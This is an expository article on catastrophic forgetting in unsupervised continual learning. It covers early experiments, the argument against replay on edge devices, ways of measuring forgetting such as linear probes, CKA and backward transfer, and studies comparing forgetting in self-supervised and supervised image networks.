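# Catastrophic forgetting in unsupervised continual learning and the cost of replay on edge devices

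## Unlabelled data streams and catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network trains on new data, it often loses much of what it had learned from older data. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference, is the central difficulty of continual learning, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. In unsupervised continual learning, the network must learn from data such as images or sensor readings without human labels.

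The problem matters in practice because cars, robots and sensors collect unlabelled data in conditions that keep changing. A network that could keep learning on the device would adapt to a new city or season without being retrained in a data centre. The best-known remedies for forgetting mix old examples into the new training data, and a common objection is that small hardware lacks the resources for this.

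### Weights and training steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through layers that multiply values by weights, add the products and apply a fixed non-linear function to the result. The output is a score for each of several categories, or a list of features that describes the input. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs that set what the function does, and a typical deep network at that time could have hundreds of millions of them.

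Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from what it should be. In supervised learning, a human label supplies the right answer, while in self-supervised learning, a widely used kind of unsupervised learning, the training signal comes from the data itself. For example, a program might crop and recolour one photograph in two different ways, and the loss is large when the network gives the two versions different features.

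The training step is the same in both cases. The program runs an example through the network, computes the loss, and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; x)$$

Here $w$ is all the weights, $x$ is the example, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The formula does not include earlier examples. The network stores what it learned from them only in its current weights, and the step changes those weights to reduce the loss on $x$ alone.

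A model with two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Example A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Training on A with a squared-error loss brings the weights to (1, 1), which gives the correct output. Example B has the input (1, 0) and the target −1. Training on B changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero, and the weights end at (−1, 1). The model now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 2 to 0, its value before training. Yet the weights (−1, 3) fit both examples, and training that alternates between A and B reaches them. The model can therefore fit both examples, and it forgot A only because of the order of the data. Van de Ven and colleagues similarly note that a full-sized network that forgets its first task when two tasks come in sequence can learn both when their examples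 are mixed.

The damage a step does depends on how much the examples overlap. If B's input had been (1, −1), each step on B would have raised one weight by as much as it lowered the other, so their sum, which is the output for A, would not have changed. Real inputs usually overlap. Two photographs of streets share most of their visual structure and so use many of the same weights, which is also why a network that has learned from one street can handle another.

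### The early experiments

Researchers already knew in the 1980s that new learning disturbs old learning. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, describes the experiment ("connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network models of the mind). The network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After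 five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right.

McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people do not forget this way. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives gradually lost those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, it again lost the first pairs almost at once. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, they did not get steadily better at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, and in some cases they got worse.

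French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the use of one set of weights for every input. Sharing weights lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen, but it also means that a change made for one input affects the others. He pictures learning as movement through a space with one dimension per weight. The first training brings the network to a point that works for the old patterns. New training moves it to a point that works for the new patterns but may lie outside the region that works for the old ones. If performance changed smoothly across this space, a short move would do little harm, but there appear to be cliffs where a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning.

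Catastrophic forgetting is an instance of the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep the old, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. A lookup table that gives every item its own slot is perfectly stable but cannot generalise. In the 1990s, researchers tried to make networks somewhat more like such a table by using sparse internal codes, in which only a few units respond to any input, so different inputs overlap less. This reduced forgetting, but according to French it also made the networks worse at generalising to new examples and at telling inputs apart. Average accuracy can hide the trade-off, because a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same mean as one that learned the first task perfectly and then could learn nothing more.

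The dilemma is still open. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents catastrophic forgetting as what happens when a conventional network learns new classes without data from the old ones, and adds that animal brains do not seem to suffer from it. This may slightly overstate how well animals retain what they learn. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly. The rats behaved much like the two-weight model, for which mixed training also made the difference.

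### Shuffled data and data in a stream

Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling. The aim is to lower the average loss over all $n$ examples, $L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(w; x_i)$, but computing the gradient of that average would mean going through the entire data set at every step. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the gradient for one randomly chosen example, or for a small random batch, equals the full gradient in expectation, so single steps are noisy but go in the right direction on average. In practice, the software shuffles the whole data set at the start of each pass, or epoch, and works through it batch by batch.

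In the chapter's example, a standard run that trains the image network ResNet-50 on 1.28 million pictures makes 90 passes in batches of 256, or 450,000 steps. Each picture therefore appears 90 times, about once every 5,000 steps. If a step damages what the network had learned about a picture, training can repair the damage when the picture next appears.

A model trained on a stream may not see earlier examples again. Suppose the data come from task A and then from task B, where a task is a stretch of the stream with its own distribution. During the second stretch, every randomly drawn example comes from B, so the expected gradient is $\nabla L_B$ and A has no influence on it. The training steps are still correct on average for the loss on B, but not for the combined loss on both tasks. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) identifies the broken assumption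 as stationarity, which in standard learning theory means that all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

The obvious way to avoid forgetting is to keep all the data and retrain on all of it whenever a decision is due. Bagus and colleagues point out that the memory and time this takes grow at least in proportion to the number of examples processed. If the model retrains from scratch after each of ten equal tasks, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tasks' worth of data instead of ten. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry still tend to retrain the whole network periodically on all their data, despite the resources this requires. Most research on continual learning rules this solution out by assuming that memory is limited.

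### Four settings

Data streams differ in what changes and in what information the learner receives about the change. The terms below describe the cases relevant to unlabelled data on small hardware.

| Setting | What it means | Example from a car's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | New kinds of thing appear over time, and the model must end up able to tell all of them apart, including kinds that never appeared together | Early footage shows cars and lorries; cyclists and trams turn up later |
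| Domain-incremental | The problem stays the same while the look of the inputs changes | The same road users appear in summer and then in snow |
| Task-free | Nobody tells the learner where one task ends and the next begins | Dusk falls gradually, with no signal that "night" has started |
| Single-pass, or online | The learner meets each example once | Each frame goes through training as it arrives and is then gone |

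A stream can be class-incremental, task-free and single-pass at once. Class-incremental and domain-incremental describe what changes in the data, task-free describes what the learner knows about the changes, and single-pass describes how often it can see each example. A fifth term, task-incremental, covers the easier case in which the model also knows at test time which task an input belongs to. A separate network for each task would then prevent forgetting entirely.

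Van de Ven and colleagues apply the term "task-free" to the data stream itself. They describe a stream by the probability $\pi_t$ that the next example comes from task $t$. In the usual laboratory set-up, one of these probabilities is 1 and the others are 0, until they switch abruptly. In a task-free stream, the probabilities change gradually, and an old task can return. This matters for methods that rely on a clear boundary between tasks, for instance as the cue to update a store of examples or save a copy of the network.

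Researchers usually build a test stream for unsupervised continual learning by splitting a labelled data set, so that a collection of handwritten digits becomes ten tasks with one digit each. The labels determine the order of the data and are later used to score the result, but the learner never sees them. Bagus and colleagues note that when each task holds a single class, naming the task gives away the class label. A method that receives this information therefore gets much of the supervision it claims to do without. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, rank the unsupervised case as the hardest because, without labels, it is difficult to tell when a new task has begun and there is little feedback for measuring what the model has lost.

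### Why the labels are missing

*Neuro-Mimetic Task-Free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps* (Vaidya, Mali and colleagues, 2024) describes self-driving cars as one of many real-world sources that generate enormous quantities of data, often without labels. A car camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images in an hour. If a person needed one minute to mark the vehicles, people and lane lines in each image, labelling that hour of footage would take 1,800 hours, and a car has several cameras and drives every day. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so nobody would label them all, but labelling even one in a hundred would take 18 hours for each hour of footage. There is also nobody in the car to label the images while the network learns.

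Training without labels can still cause forgetting, because each training step changes shared weights whether the loss comes from human annotations or from comparing two crops of the same frame. How much an unlabelled learner forgets in practice has to be measured experimentally.

### The argument against replay on small devices

Replay means mixing old examples into new training. Rehearsal is replay with real past examples, which are kept in a rehearsal buffer. Generative replay uses artificial examples from a generator, a model that has learned to produce data resembling the old data. An edge device is a computer that processes data where it is produced, and can be anything from a microcontroller that runs on milliwatts to the main computer of a car.

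The case against using the one on the other turns up in the related-work section of the paper by Vaidya and colleagues, who develop a method that stores no past examples. They make it in passing, over three paragraphs. As a chain of premises it runs like this:

1. Unsupervised learners forget badly enough to need a remedy. Cars and robots produce data without labels, which makes unsupervised learning valuable there, and so someone has to solve catastrophic forgetting for unsupervised learners too.

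2. The main remedies replay the past. Vaidya and colleagues call the synthesis of old samples a prevalent approach and set rehearsal from stored data beside it. Van de Ven and colleagues likewise describe replay as perhaps the most widely used approach in continual learning as a whole.

3. Storing examples takes memory, and generating them takes both memory and computation, in amounts that grow with how much the model has to retain. The paper's example on the generative side is a 2021 method by Ayub and Wagner that uses encoder networks to regenerate data from earlier tasks. Every new task adds networks to keep and time to train them. On the storage side, a buffer needs enough samples to capture the variety within every task so far.

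4. Edge devices, including those in self-driving cars, lack these resources. Their memory is often too small for an adequate sample of each task, and a buffer that represents the past poorly protects it poorly.

These premises imply that replay is impractical on edge devices, and that a network learning there from unlabelled data needs some other protection against forgetting.

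## What an unsupervised model loses, and how the loss is measured

The argument against replay starts from the premise that unsupervised learners forget badly enough to need a remedy. Testing that premise requires a measure of forgetting, and the right measure depends on the kind of model. A clustering model represents each group of similar inputs with a vector called a prototype, and new data can pull prototypes away from the old groups. A generator can stop producing some of the data it once produced. An encoder, which turns an input into a list of features, can stop recording details that distinguish old inputs.

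### Prototypes that follow the newest data

Many online clustering models respond to an input $x$ by finding the nearest prototype $m$ and moving it a fraction $a$ of the way towards $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + a(x - m) = (1-a)\,m + a\,x$$

Each update multiplies the weight of a prototype's old value by $1-a$, so after $n$ inputs from a new task that weight is $(1-a)^n$. Vaidya and colleagues train self-organizing maps, which arrange prototypes on a grid, with a learning rate that starts at 0.07 and decays. If the rate stayed at 0.07, the old value's weight would fall below half after ten new inputs and to $0.93^{50}$, or about 2.7%, after 50.

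Suppose a prototype sits at 0 on a number line and the new task's inputs all lie at 10. After 50 of these inputs, the prototype has moved to 9.73, and no prototype is left near the old inputs around 0. A smaller learning rate $a$ only delays this. At $a = 0.01$, the old value still has 61% of the weight after 50 new inputs but less than 1% after 500, and the prototype also learns new inputs more slowly.

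A true running mean avoids the fading by setting $a$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs assigned to the prototype so far. The first input then weighs as much as the latest. But a prototype that has averaged 50 inputs at 0 and 50 at 10 ends up at 5, where neither task has any data. With images, the prototype becomes a blurred overlay of two kinds of picture.

Neither problem arises if the new inputs are closest to a different prototype, because a prototype that is never the nearest never moves. But new inputs are often closest to an old prototype. Vaidya and colleagues note that images of different digits share a black background, so a new digit is closer to a trained prototype than to an untrained one. By the end of a stream of ten digits, the prototypes in their classical map were largely 8s and 9s.

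### What a generator no longer produces

A generator that learns the digits 0 to 4 and then trains on 5 to 9 may end up drawing excellent 7s and no 2s. Image quality alone would not reveal this loss, so a useful test has to compare the generator's output with the full range of data it is supposed to cover.

Wang and colleagues define forgetting for any kind of model as the change in its test score on each task from when it learned the task to the end of the sequence, averaged over tasks. For generators, they name two possible scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the mean and spread of features that a separately trained network extracts from real and generated images, and a lower value is better. The Inception Score is high when a classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the classes appear equally often.

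With a perfect digit classifier, a generator that draws all ten digits clearly and equally often has an Inception Score of 10, and one that has lost five of them scores at most 5. However, a generator that drew only one fixed picture of each digit would also score 10, because the score does not measure variety within a class. The Fréchet distance is sensitive to that variety, but it combines poor images and missing classes in one number, so a rise does not show which has occurred. Both scores also depend on a separate network, which may be unreliable on data unlike its own training images.

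### When an encoder's features change

Features are harder to assess because they can change completely without losing information. Suppose an encoder gives each photograph two features and puts every cat at (1, 0) and every dog at (−1, 0). A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature labels every photograph correctly. Further training then rotates the features by 90 degrees, so cats move to (0, 1) and dogs to (0, −1). The first feature is now zero for every photograph, so the old classifier can no longer separate cats from dogs, but a new classifier that uses the sign of the second feature labels them all correctly. If training had moved every photograph to (0, 0), no new classifier could separate them.

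A linear probe distinguishes these two cases. The experimenter freezes the encoder, trains a new linear classifier on its features using labelled examples from the old task, and tests the classifier on held-out ones. The probe is as accurate as before in the rotated case, but its accuracy falls to chance in the collapsed case.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two encoders without labels. Both encoders process the same inputs, which gives two tables of features, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The linear version is

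$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two encoders arrange the inputs in the same pattern, and a value near 0 means that the patterns have little in common. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain, CKA does not change when the features rotate or when all of them grow by the same factor. The rotated cats and dogs therefore give a CKA of exactly 1, in agreement with the probe.

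Other changes can make CKA overstate or understate what a model has lost. If two uncorrelated features have equal spread and the first is stretched tenfold, CKA drops to 0.71, although a linear classifier could undo the change by dividing one weight by ten. If the first feature already has ten times the spread of the second, deleting the second leaves CKA above 0.9999, even if only the second feature separated cats from dogs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) also proves that moving the features of a single input far enough from the rest can bring CKA close to zero, even when the features of every other input are unchanged.

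Real training rarely rotates all the features together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats each pattern a network has learned, such as "yellow", as a direction in its feature space, and tracks how training rotates and shrinks these directions. If a direction rotates but stays at right angles to the others, later layers can recover the pattern by realigning their weights. If it rotates towards another direction, the two patterns start to share space, and any linear readout of one picks up noise from the other. The paper measures this sharing by allocated capacity, which later layers cannot restore once it is lost. Allocated capacity is 1 for a pattern with a direction to itself and 0.5 for each of two equally strong patterns that point the same way.

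### Change and forgetting in experiments

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured how much of the apparent forgetting in real networks comes from representations changing without losing information about old tasks. They trained image networks, most of them with labels, on one task after another, with a separate output classifier for each task. They then tested the networks on old tasks with the original classifier and with a new linear probe, and called the drop in probe accuracy representation forgetting.

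The simplest experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, split into two tasks of five classes each. After a network trained on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Probe accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1% in the last block of layers, and rose by about one point in the first two blocks. CKA, which Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) had used on the same pair of tasks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, was only 0.22 for the last block, suggesting far more damage.

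A longer sequence used CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes. These are the results for the first task, in per cent, from networks trained with labels:

| Training | Accuracy just after task 1 | Original classifier after task 10 | New probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Replay, 5 stored images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

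The unprotected network lost 61 points when tested with the original classifier, but a new probe recovered 44 of them. The larger buffer improved the original classifier's result by 40 points and the probe's by only 11, so the measured benefit of a buffer depends heavily on which of the two is used.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied this gap in *Heads collapse, features stay*, again with labels. They call the loss at the output "shallow" forgetting and the loss that remains with a new probe "deep" forgetting. Small buffers prevented deep forgetting, but the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

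An encoder trained without labels has no output classifier of its own, so only the probe result is available. Davari and colleagues ran the CIFAR-100 sequence with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. Probe accuracy on the first task started lower than it did with labels, dropped when the second task arrived and then stayed nearly flat.

These results do not establish that the networks remembered their old tasks. The probe is a new classifier trained on old data, and it can use any helpful feature, wherever the network learned it. A network that has never processed a picture of a horse may still have useful features for horses from training on dogs and deer. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on a sequence of 19 image tasks. For each of the first nine tasks, a second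 network trained on the same sequence with that task left out. Immediately after the task, the network that had trained on it led by 12 to 23 points in probe accuracy. By the end of the sequence the lead was only 0.1 to 2.3 points, so almost everything the probe could still use was also available to a network that had never learned the task.

Hess and colleagues therefore measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from the task:

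$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}$$

If probe accuracy on a task is 70% before training on it, 80% afterwards and 71% at the end, the network has lost nine of the ten points it gained, or 90%. By this measure, the features lost about as much as the outputs did, except on the first few tasks. The loss also made the features less useful for new problems. When the experimenters saved a copy of the network after every task and combined the features of all the copies, accuracy on a task outside the sequence rose by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the single network.

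The two studies are compatible. Davari and colleagues showed that an old classifier's failure exaggerates how much the network has lost, and Hess and colleagues showed that a good probe result exaggerates how much it has kept. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) also found a mixture of change and loss. In *Lost or Hidden?*, they trained networks with labels on two CIFAR-10 tasks, then fitted a linear map from the new features back to the old ones. Without protection against forgetting, accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. The map restored most of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the old features, but not all of it.

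A change in the features that loses no information can still make a working device fail. If a car's encoder feeds a pedestrian detector trained at the factory, for example, rotating the features breaks the detector. Refitting it would take labelled examples, which the car does not collect. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) found that networks trained with replay could still do their old tasks while their features kept drifting. Tying the features to their old values reduced the drift but made the networks worse at learning later tasks.

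### Scores for a sequence of tasks

Experimenters usually test every task after each stage of training and enter the results in a table. Here is an invented one for three tasks, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | | |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 88 | |
| After stage 3 | 50 | 75 | 86 |

Let $A_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after stage $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, and backward transfer is the mean change in each earlier task since the model learned it:

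$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{T,i} \qquad\quad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,i} - A_{i,i}\right)$$

In the example, average accuracy is (50 + 75 + 86)/3 = 70.3. Backward transfer is ((50 − 90) + (75 − 88))/2 = −26.5, so the model lost an average of 26.5 points on each earlier task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) equates a large negative backward transfer with catastrophic forgetting. A positive value means later training improved accuracy on the earlier tasks.

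Average accuracy alone would not show the forgetting in this table. Backward transfer does, but it would not show a failure to learn, because an encoder that never changes after its random initialisation has nothing to forget and so has a backward transfer of exactly zero. Reporting both with the accuracy on each task just after learning it, which averages 88 here, makes it much easier to distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn.

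Some papers also report average forgetting, which *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) measures from the best earlier score on each task instead of the first. In the example it is 26.5, the same size as backward transfer. If task 1's score had risen to 94 at stage 2 before falling to 50, average forgetting would be 28.5 and backward transfer would still be −26.5. The sign of backward transfer also needs checking, because Vaidya and colleagues mark lower values as better, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mark higher values as better.

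### Accuracy for models that never learned labels

An unsupervised model does not output class labels, so filling in such a table requires an additional step. For encoders, the two most common choices are linear probes and nearest-neighbour probes, according to the survey *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026).

Probe results are comparable only if the probes were trained on the same data. Davari and colleagues trained each probe on a single old task. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) trains one probe on the data of all tasks, which is a harder test because the probe must also separate classes that never appeared together in the encoder's training. Either way, a linear probe misses information that only a non-linear classifier could extract, and it tests only for the labelled classes. For example, an encoder could lose all information about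 the weather without affecting the results of a probe for vehicle types.

A nearest-neighbour probe needs no training. It finds the labelled examples whose features are most similar to those of a test input and takes a vote among their labels. Hess and colleagues repeated their measurements with 20 neighbours and got similar results. Because the method depends on distances, stretching one unimportant feature can change which examples are nearest and lower the score. A linear probe could compensate by giving that feature a smaller weight.

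The usual score for clustering models is clustering accuracy, the share of test inputs that fall in a cluster with the right class name. Labelled examples are used to name the clusters. Vaidya and colleagues use a version that counts how often each prototype was the best match for each class and corrects for how common the class is. The score tends to rise with the number of prototypes. With one prototype for every training image, each prototype would have the correct name for its own image, even though the model would have grouped nothing. Their largest map for ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters has 1,225 prototypes, so its score shows whether one class dominates each small region of the map, but not whether the model has found ten groups.

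All these accuracy measures need labels at test time. A device in the field has none, so it cannot use them to calculate how much it has forgotten. CKA needs no labels, but it requires the old and new encoders to process the same inputs. The device would have to keep a sample of old inputs, along with their old features or a copy of the old encoder. The argument against replay is based on the assumption that the device has little room for past data, and this sample would take up some of that room.

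## Whether unsupervised models forget less than supervised ones

In 2021, two research groups trained networks on the same sequences of images with and without labels, and both found that the networks trained without labels forgot much less. If that holds in general, it undermines the first premise of the argument against replay. Later experiments suggest that many self-supervised encoders do forget less, but not because the labels are missing, and that the advantage does not extend to every kind of unsupervised model.

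### SimSiam and Barlow Twins

*Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Madaan, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) compared supervised training with two self-supervised methods. Both methods train the network to produce similar representations for two altered views of the same image, but they differ in how they prevent it from producing the same representation for every image.

In SimSiam, the encoder and a small network attached to it, called the projector, turn the two views into vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. A second small network, the predictor, turns $z_1$ into $p_1$, a prediction of $z_2$, and turns $z_2$ into $p_2$, a prediction of $z_1$. The loss is

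$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(p_1, z_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(p_2, z_1)$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A network that gave every image the same vector could reach the lowest possible loss, −1, without learning anything. SimSiam avoids this by treating $z_1$ and $z_2$ as fixed targets, so each training step changes the weights only through the predictions.

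Barlow Twins works on a whole batch of images. For every pair of features $i$ and $j$, the program computes $C_{ij}$, the correlation across the batch between feature $i$ in the first views and feature $j$ in the second views. The loss is

$$\ell = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The first sum is small when each feature has the same value in both views, and the second is small when different features carry different information. Suppose an encoder has two features and both measure how striped an image is. Every correlation is then 1, and the loss is $2\lambda$. If the second feature instead measures something unrelated to stripes, and neither feature changes between views, the loss is zero. A feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so describing every image alike does not lower this loss.

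### The comparisons of 2021

Madaan and colleagues split three small-image datasets into sequences of tasks. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, and CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet each into 20 tasks of five classes. They then tested the frozen features on every task with a nearest-neighbour probe. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with average forgetting in percentage points in brackets.

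| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, no protection | 82.9 (14.3) | 61.1 (31.2) | 53.1 (33.2) |
| Labels, Dark Experience Replay | 91.4 (5.7) | 79.5 (12.8) | 68.0 (17.7) |
| SimSiam, no protection | 90.1 (5.4) | 75.4 (10.2) | 71.1 (9.5) |
| Barlow Twins, no protection | 87.7 (4.1) | 72.0 (9.5) | 66.3 (8.9) |
| Labels, joint training | 97.8 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
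| SimSiam, joint training | 95.8 | 86.3 | 82.9 |

Dark Experience Replay stores old images with the outputs the network gave for them, and trains the network to keep reproducing those outputs. It was the most accurate supervised method on the two CIFAR sequences. SimSiam, an unsupervised method, forgot less than Dark Experience Replay on all three sequences, even without any protection against forgetting, and was more accurate on Tiny-ImageNet.

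On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy on each task averaged about 91% with labels and 85% with SimSiam, calculated by adding the forgetting back to the final scores. The supervised network therefore learned the tasks better at first, but its final accuracy was 14 points lower.

Methods for preventing forgetting helped SimSiam less than they helped supervised training. A label-free version of Dark Experience Replay raised SimSiam's accuracy by only one or two points. Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, raised it to 80.1% on CIFAR-100 but lowered Barlow Twins' accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by nine points. Replay was still useful without labels. LUMP, a replay method introduced in the same study, blends stored images into new ones. It did best on the two longer sequences and cut SimSiam's forgetting on CIFAR-100 to 4.7 points.

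Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, made a similar comparison at a larger scale. They split ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, into four parts and trained on them in sequence. Their main self-supervised method was MoCo-v2, which teaches a network to match two views of one image and tell them apart from other images. The gap to joint training in the table is the average difference in linear-probe accuracy on 12 other data sets. Backward transfer comes from a nearest-neighbour probe on the earlier parts of ImageNet.

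| How the four parts differ | Gap, labels | Gap, MoCo-v2 | Backward transfer, labels | Backward transfer, MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 4.8 | 1.0 | −9.5 | +3.6 |
| Random classes | 10.7 | 1.1 | −20.6 | −5.2 |
| Dissimilar classes | 15.8 | 4.6 | −40.4 | −13.2 |

The self-supervised network did better in every comparison, but both networks lost more as the parts became less alike. With dissimilar classes, even MoCo-v2 lost 13 points on the earlier parts. Replaying 10% of each earlier part, together with a penalty on changes to important weights, reduced its gap to joint training from 4.6 points to 2.1. In another sequence, the classes stayed the same while the style of the images changed, which the paper compares to driving data from different cities and weather. Replaying 10% eliminated the gap in that sequence.

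### Three explanations for the difference

In their July 2026 survey, Masip and colleagues review three explanations for this robustness.

One reason self-supervised models may forget less is that their features are not tied to a particular task. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can ignore everything else in the picture, but one trained to recognise two crops of the same photograph among many others needs to encode textures, outlines and parts. Most of these also occur in later photographs, so training on those photographs tends to maintain the features instead of overwriting them. In line with this, Madaan and colleagues found that SimSiam features learned on the CIFAR-10 sequence gave 34.5% accuracy on the 100 unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 17.4% for supervised features. This evidence is correlational, because the two kinds of training differ in several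 ways besides the loss, including the extra networks that self-supervised methods attach to the encoder.

The second explanation is that supervised training discards information another task might need. Late in training, a supervised network tends to map all images of a class to nearly the same point, an effect called neural collapse. This makes the classes easy to separate but removes the differences within each class. In the related tunnel effect, the deeper layers of supervised networks use fewer and fewer independent directions. According to Masip and colleagues, the tunnel effect is worse when a task has few classes, as tasks in continual learning usually do. Many self-supervised losses directly counteract such collapse, as the second sum in the Barlow Twins loss does. Most of the evidence for this explanation is also correlational, but one group has changed the collapse experimentally.

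The third explanation is that self-supervised training ends in flatter regions of the loss, where the same amount of new training would do less damage to old tasks. Near a minimum, moving one weight by a distance $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A move of 0.2 raises the loss by 1.0 if the curvature is 50, but by only 0.1 if it is 5. To measure flatness, Hu and colleagues moved the weights by up to 10% of their overall size and recorded the largest relative drop in nearest-neighbour accuracy. The drop was between 19% and 47% for the supervised networks and between 8% and 14% for the self-supervised ones.

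Hu and colleagues offer flatness as a hypothesis, and two details in the experiments cast doubt on a simple causal reading. Among their supervised networks, those trained on dissimilar classes forgot the most but had the smallest drop, 19%. When Madaan and colleagues plotted the loss for the first task, the surfaces looked much the same for all methods just after that task, and the self-supervised ones looked flatter only after the twentieth. The flatness in those plots could therefore result from less forgetting rather than cause it.

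### Supervised training with a projector

Self-supervised methods usually attach a projector to the encoder during training and discard it afterwards, while ordinary supervised training has none. In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) added a projector to supervised training to test whether this explains the difference in forgetting. They used no method to reduce forgetting. Their nearest-neighbour probe chose among all the classes in a data set, which is harder than choosing within one task, so the scores are lower than those of Madaan and colleagues.

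| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| Labels and projector | 65.9 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 76.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| SimCLR | 72.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 54.7 |

With the projector, supervised training overtook both self-supervised methods on three of the four sequences. Self-supervision kept its lead on CIFAR-10, where each task has only two classes. The projector also reduced forgetting. When a network learned CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12.4 points with labels alone, 9.7 with self-supervision, and 4.5 with labels and a projector.

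This is causal evidence that the projector protects the features, since the encoder and the labels were the same. The projector also prevented neural collapse and spread the features over more directions, which supports the second explanation. This result does not prove that preventing collapse reduced forgetting, because a projector also changes other aspects of training. Most of the gain came from the projector's batch normalisation, which gives every feature a standard mean and spread across the batch. On the five-task CIFAR-100 sequence, a purely linear projector gave 46.7%, adding batch normalisation raised this to 57.3%, and the full projector reached 61.5%.

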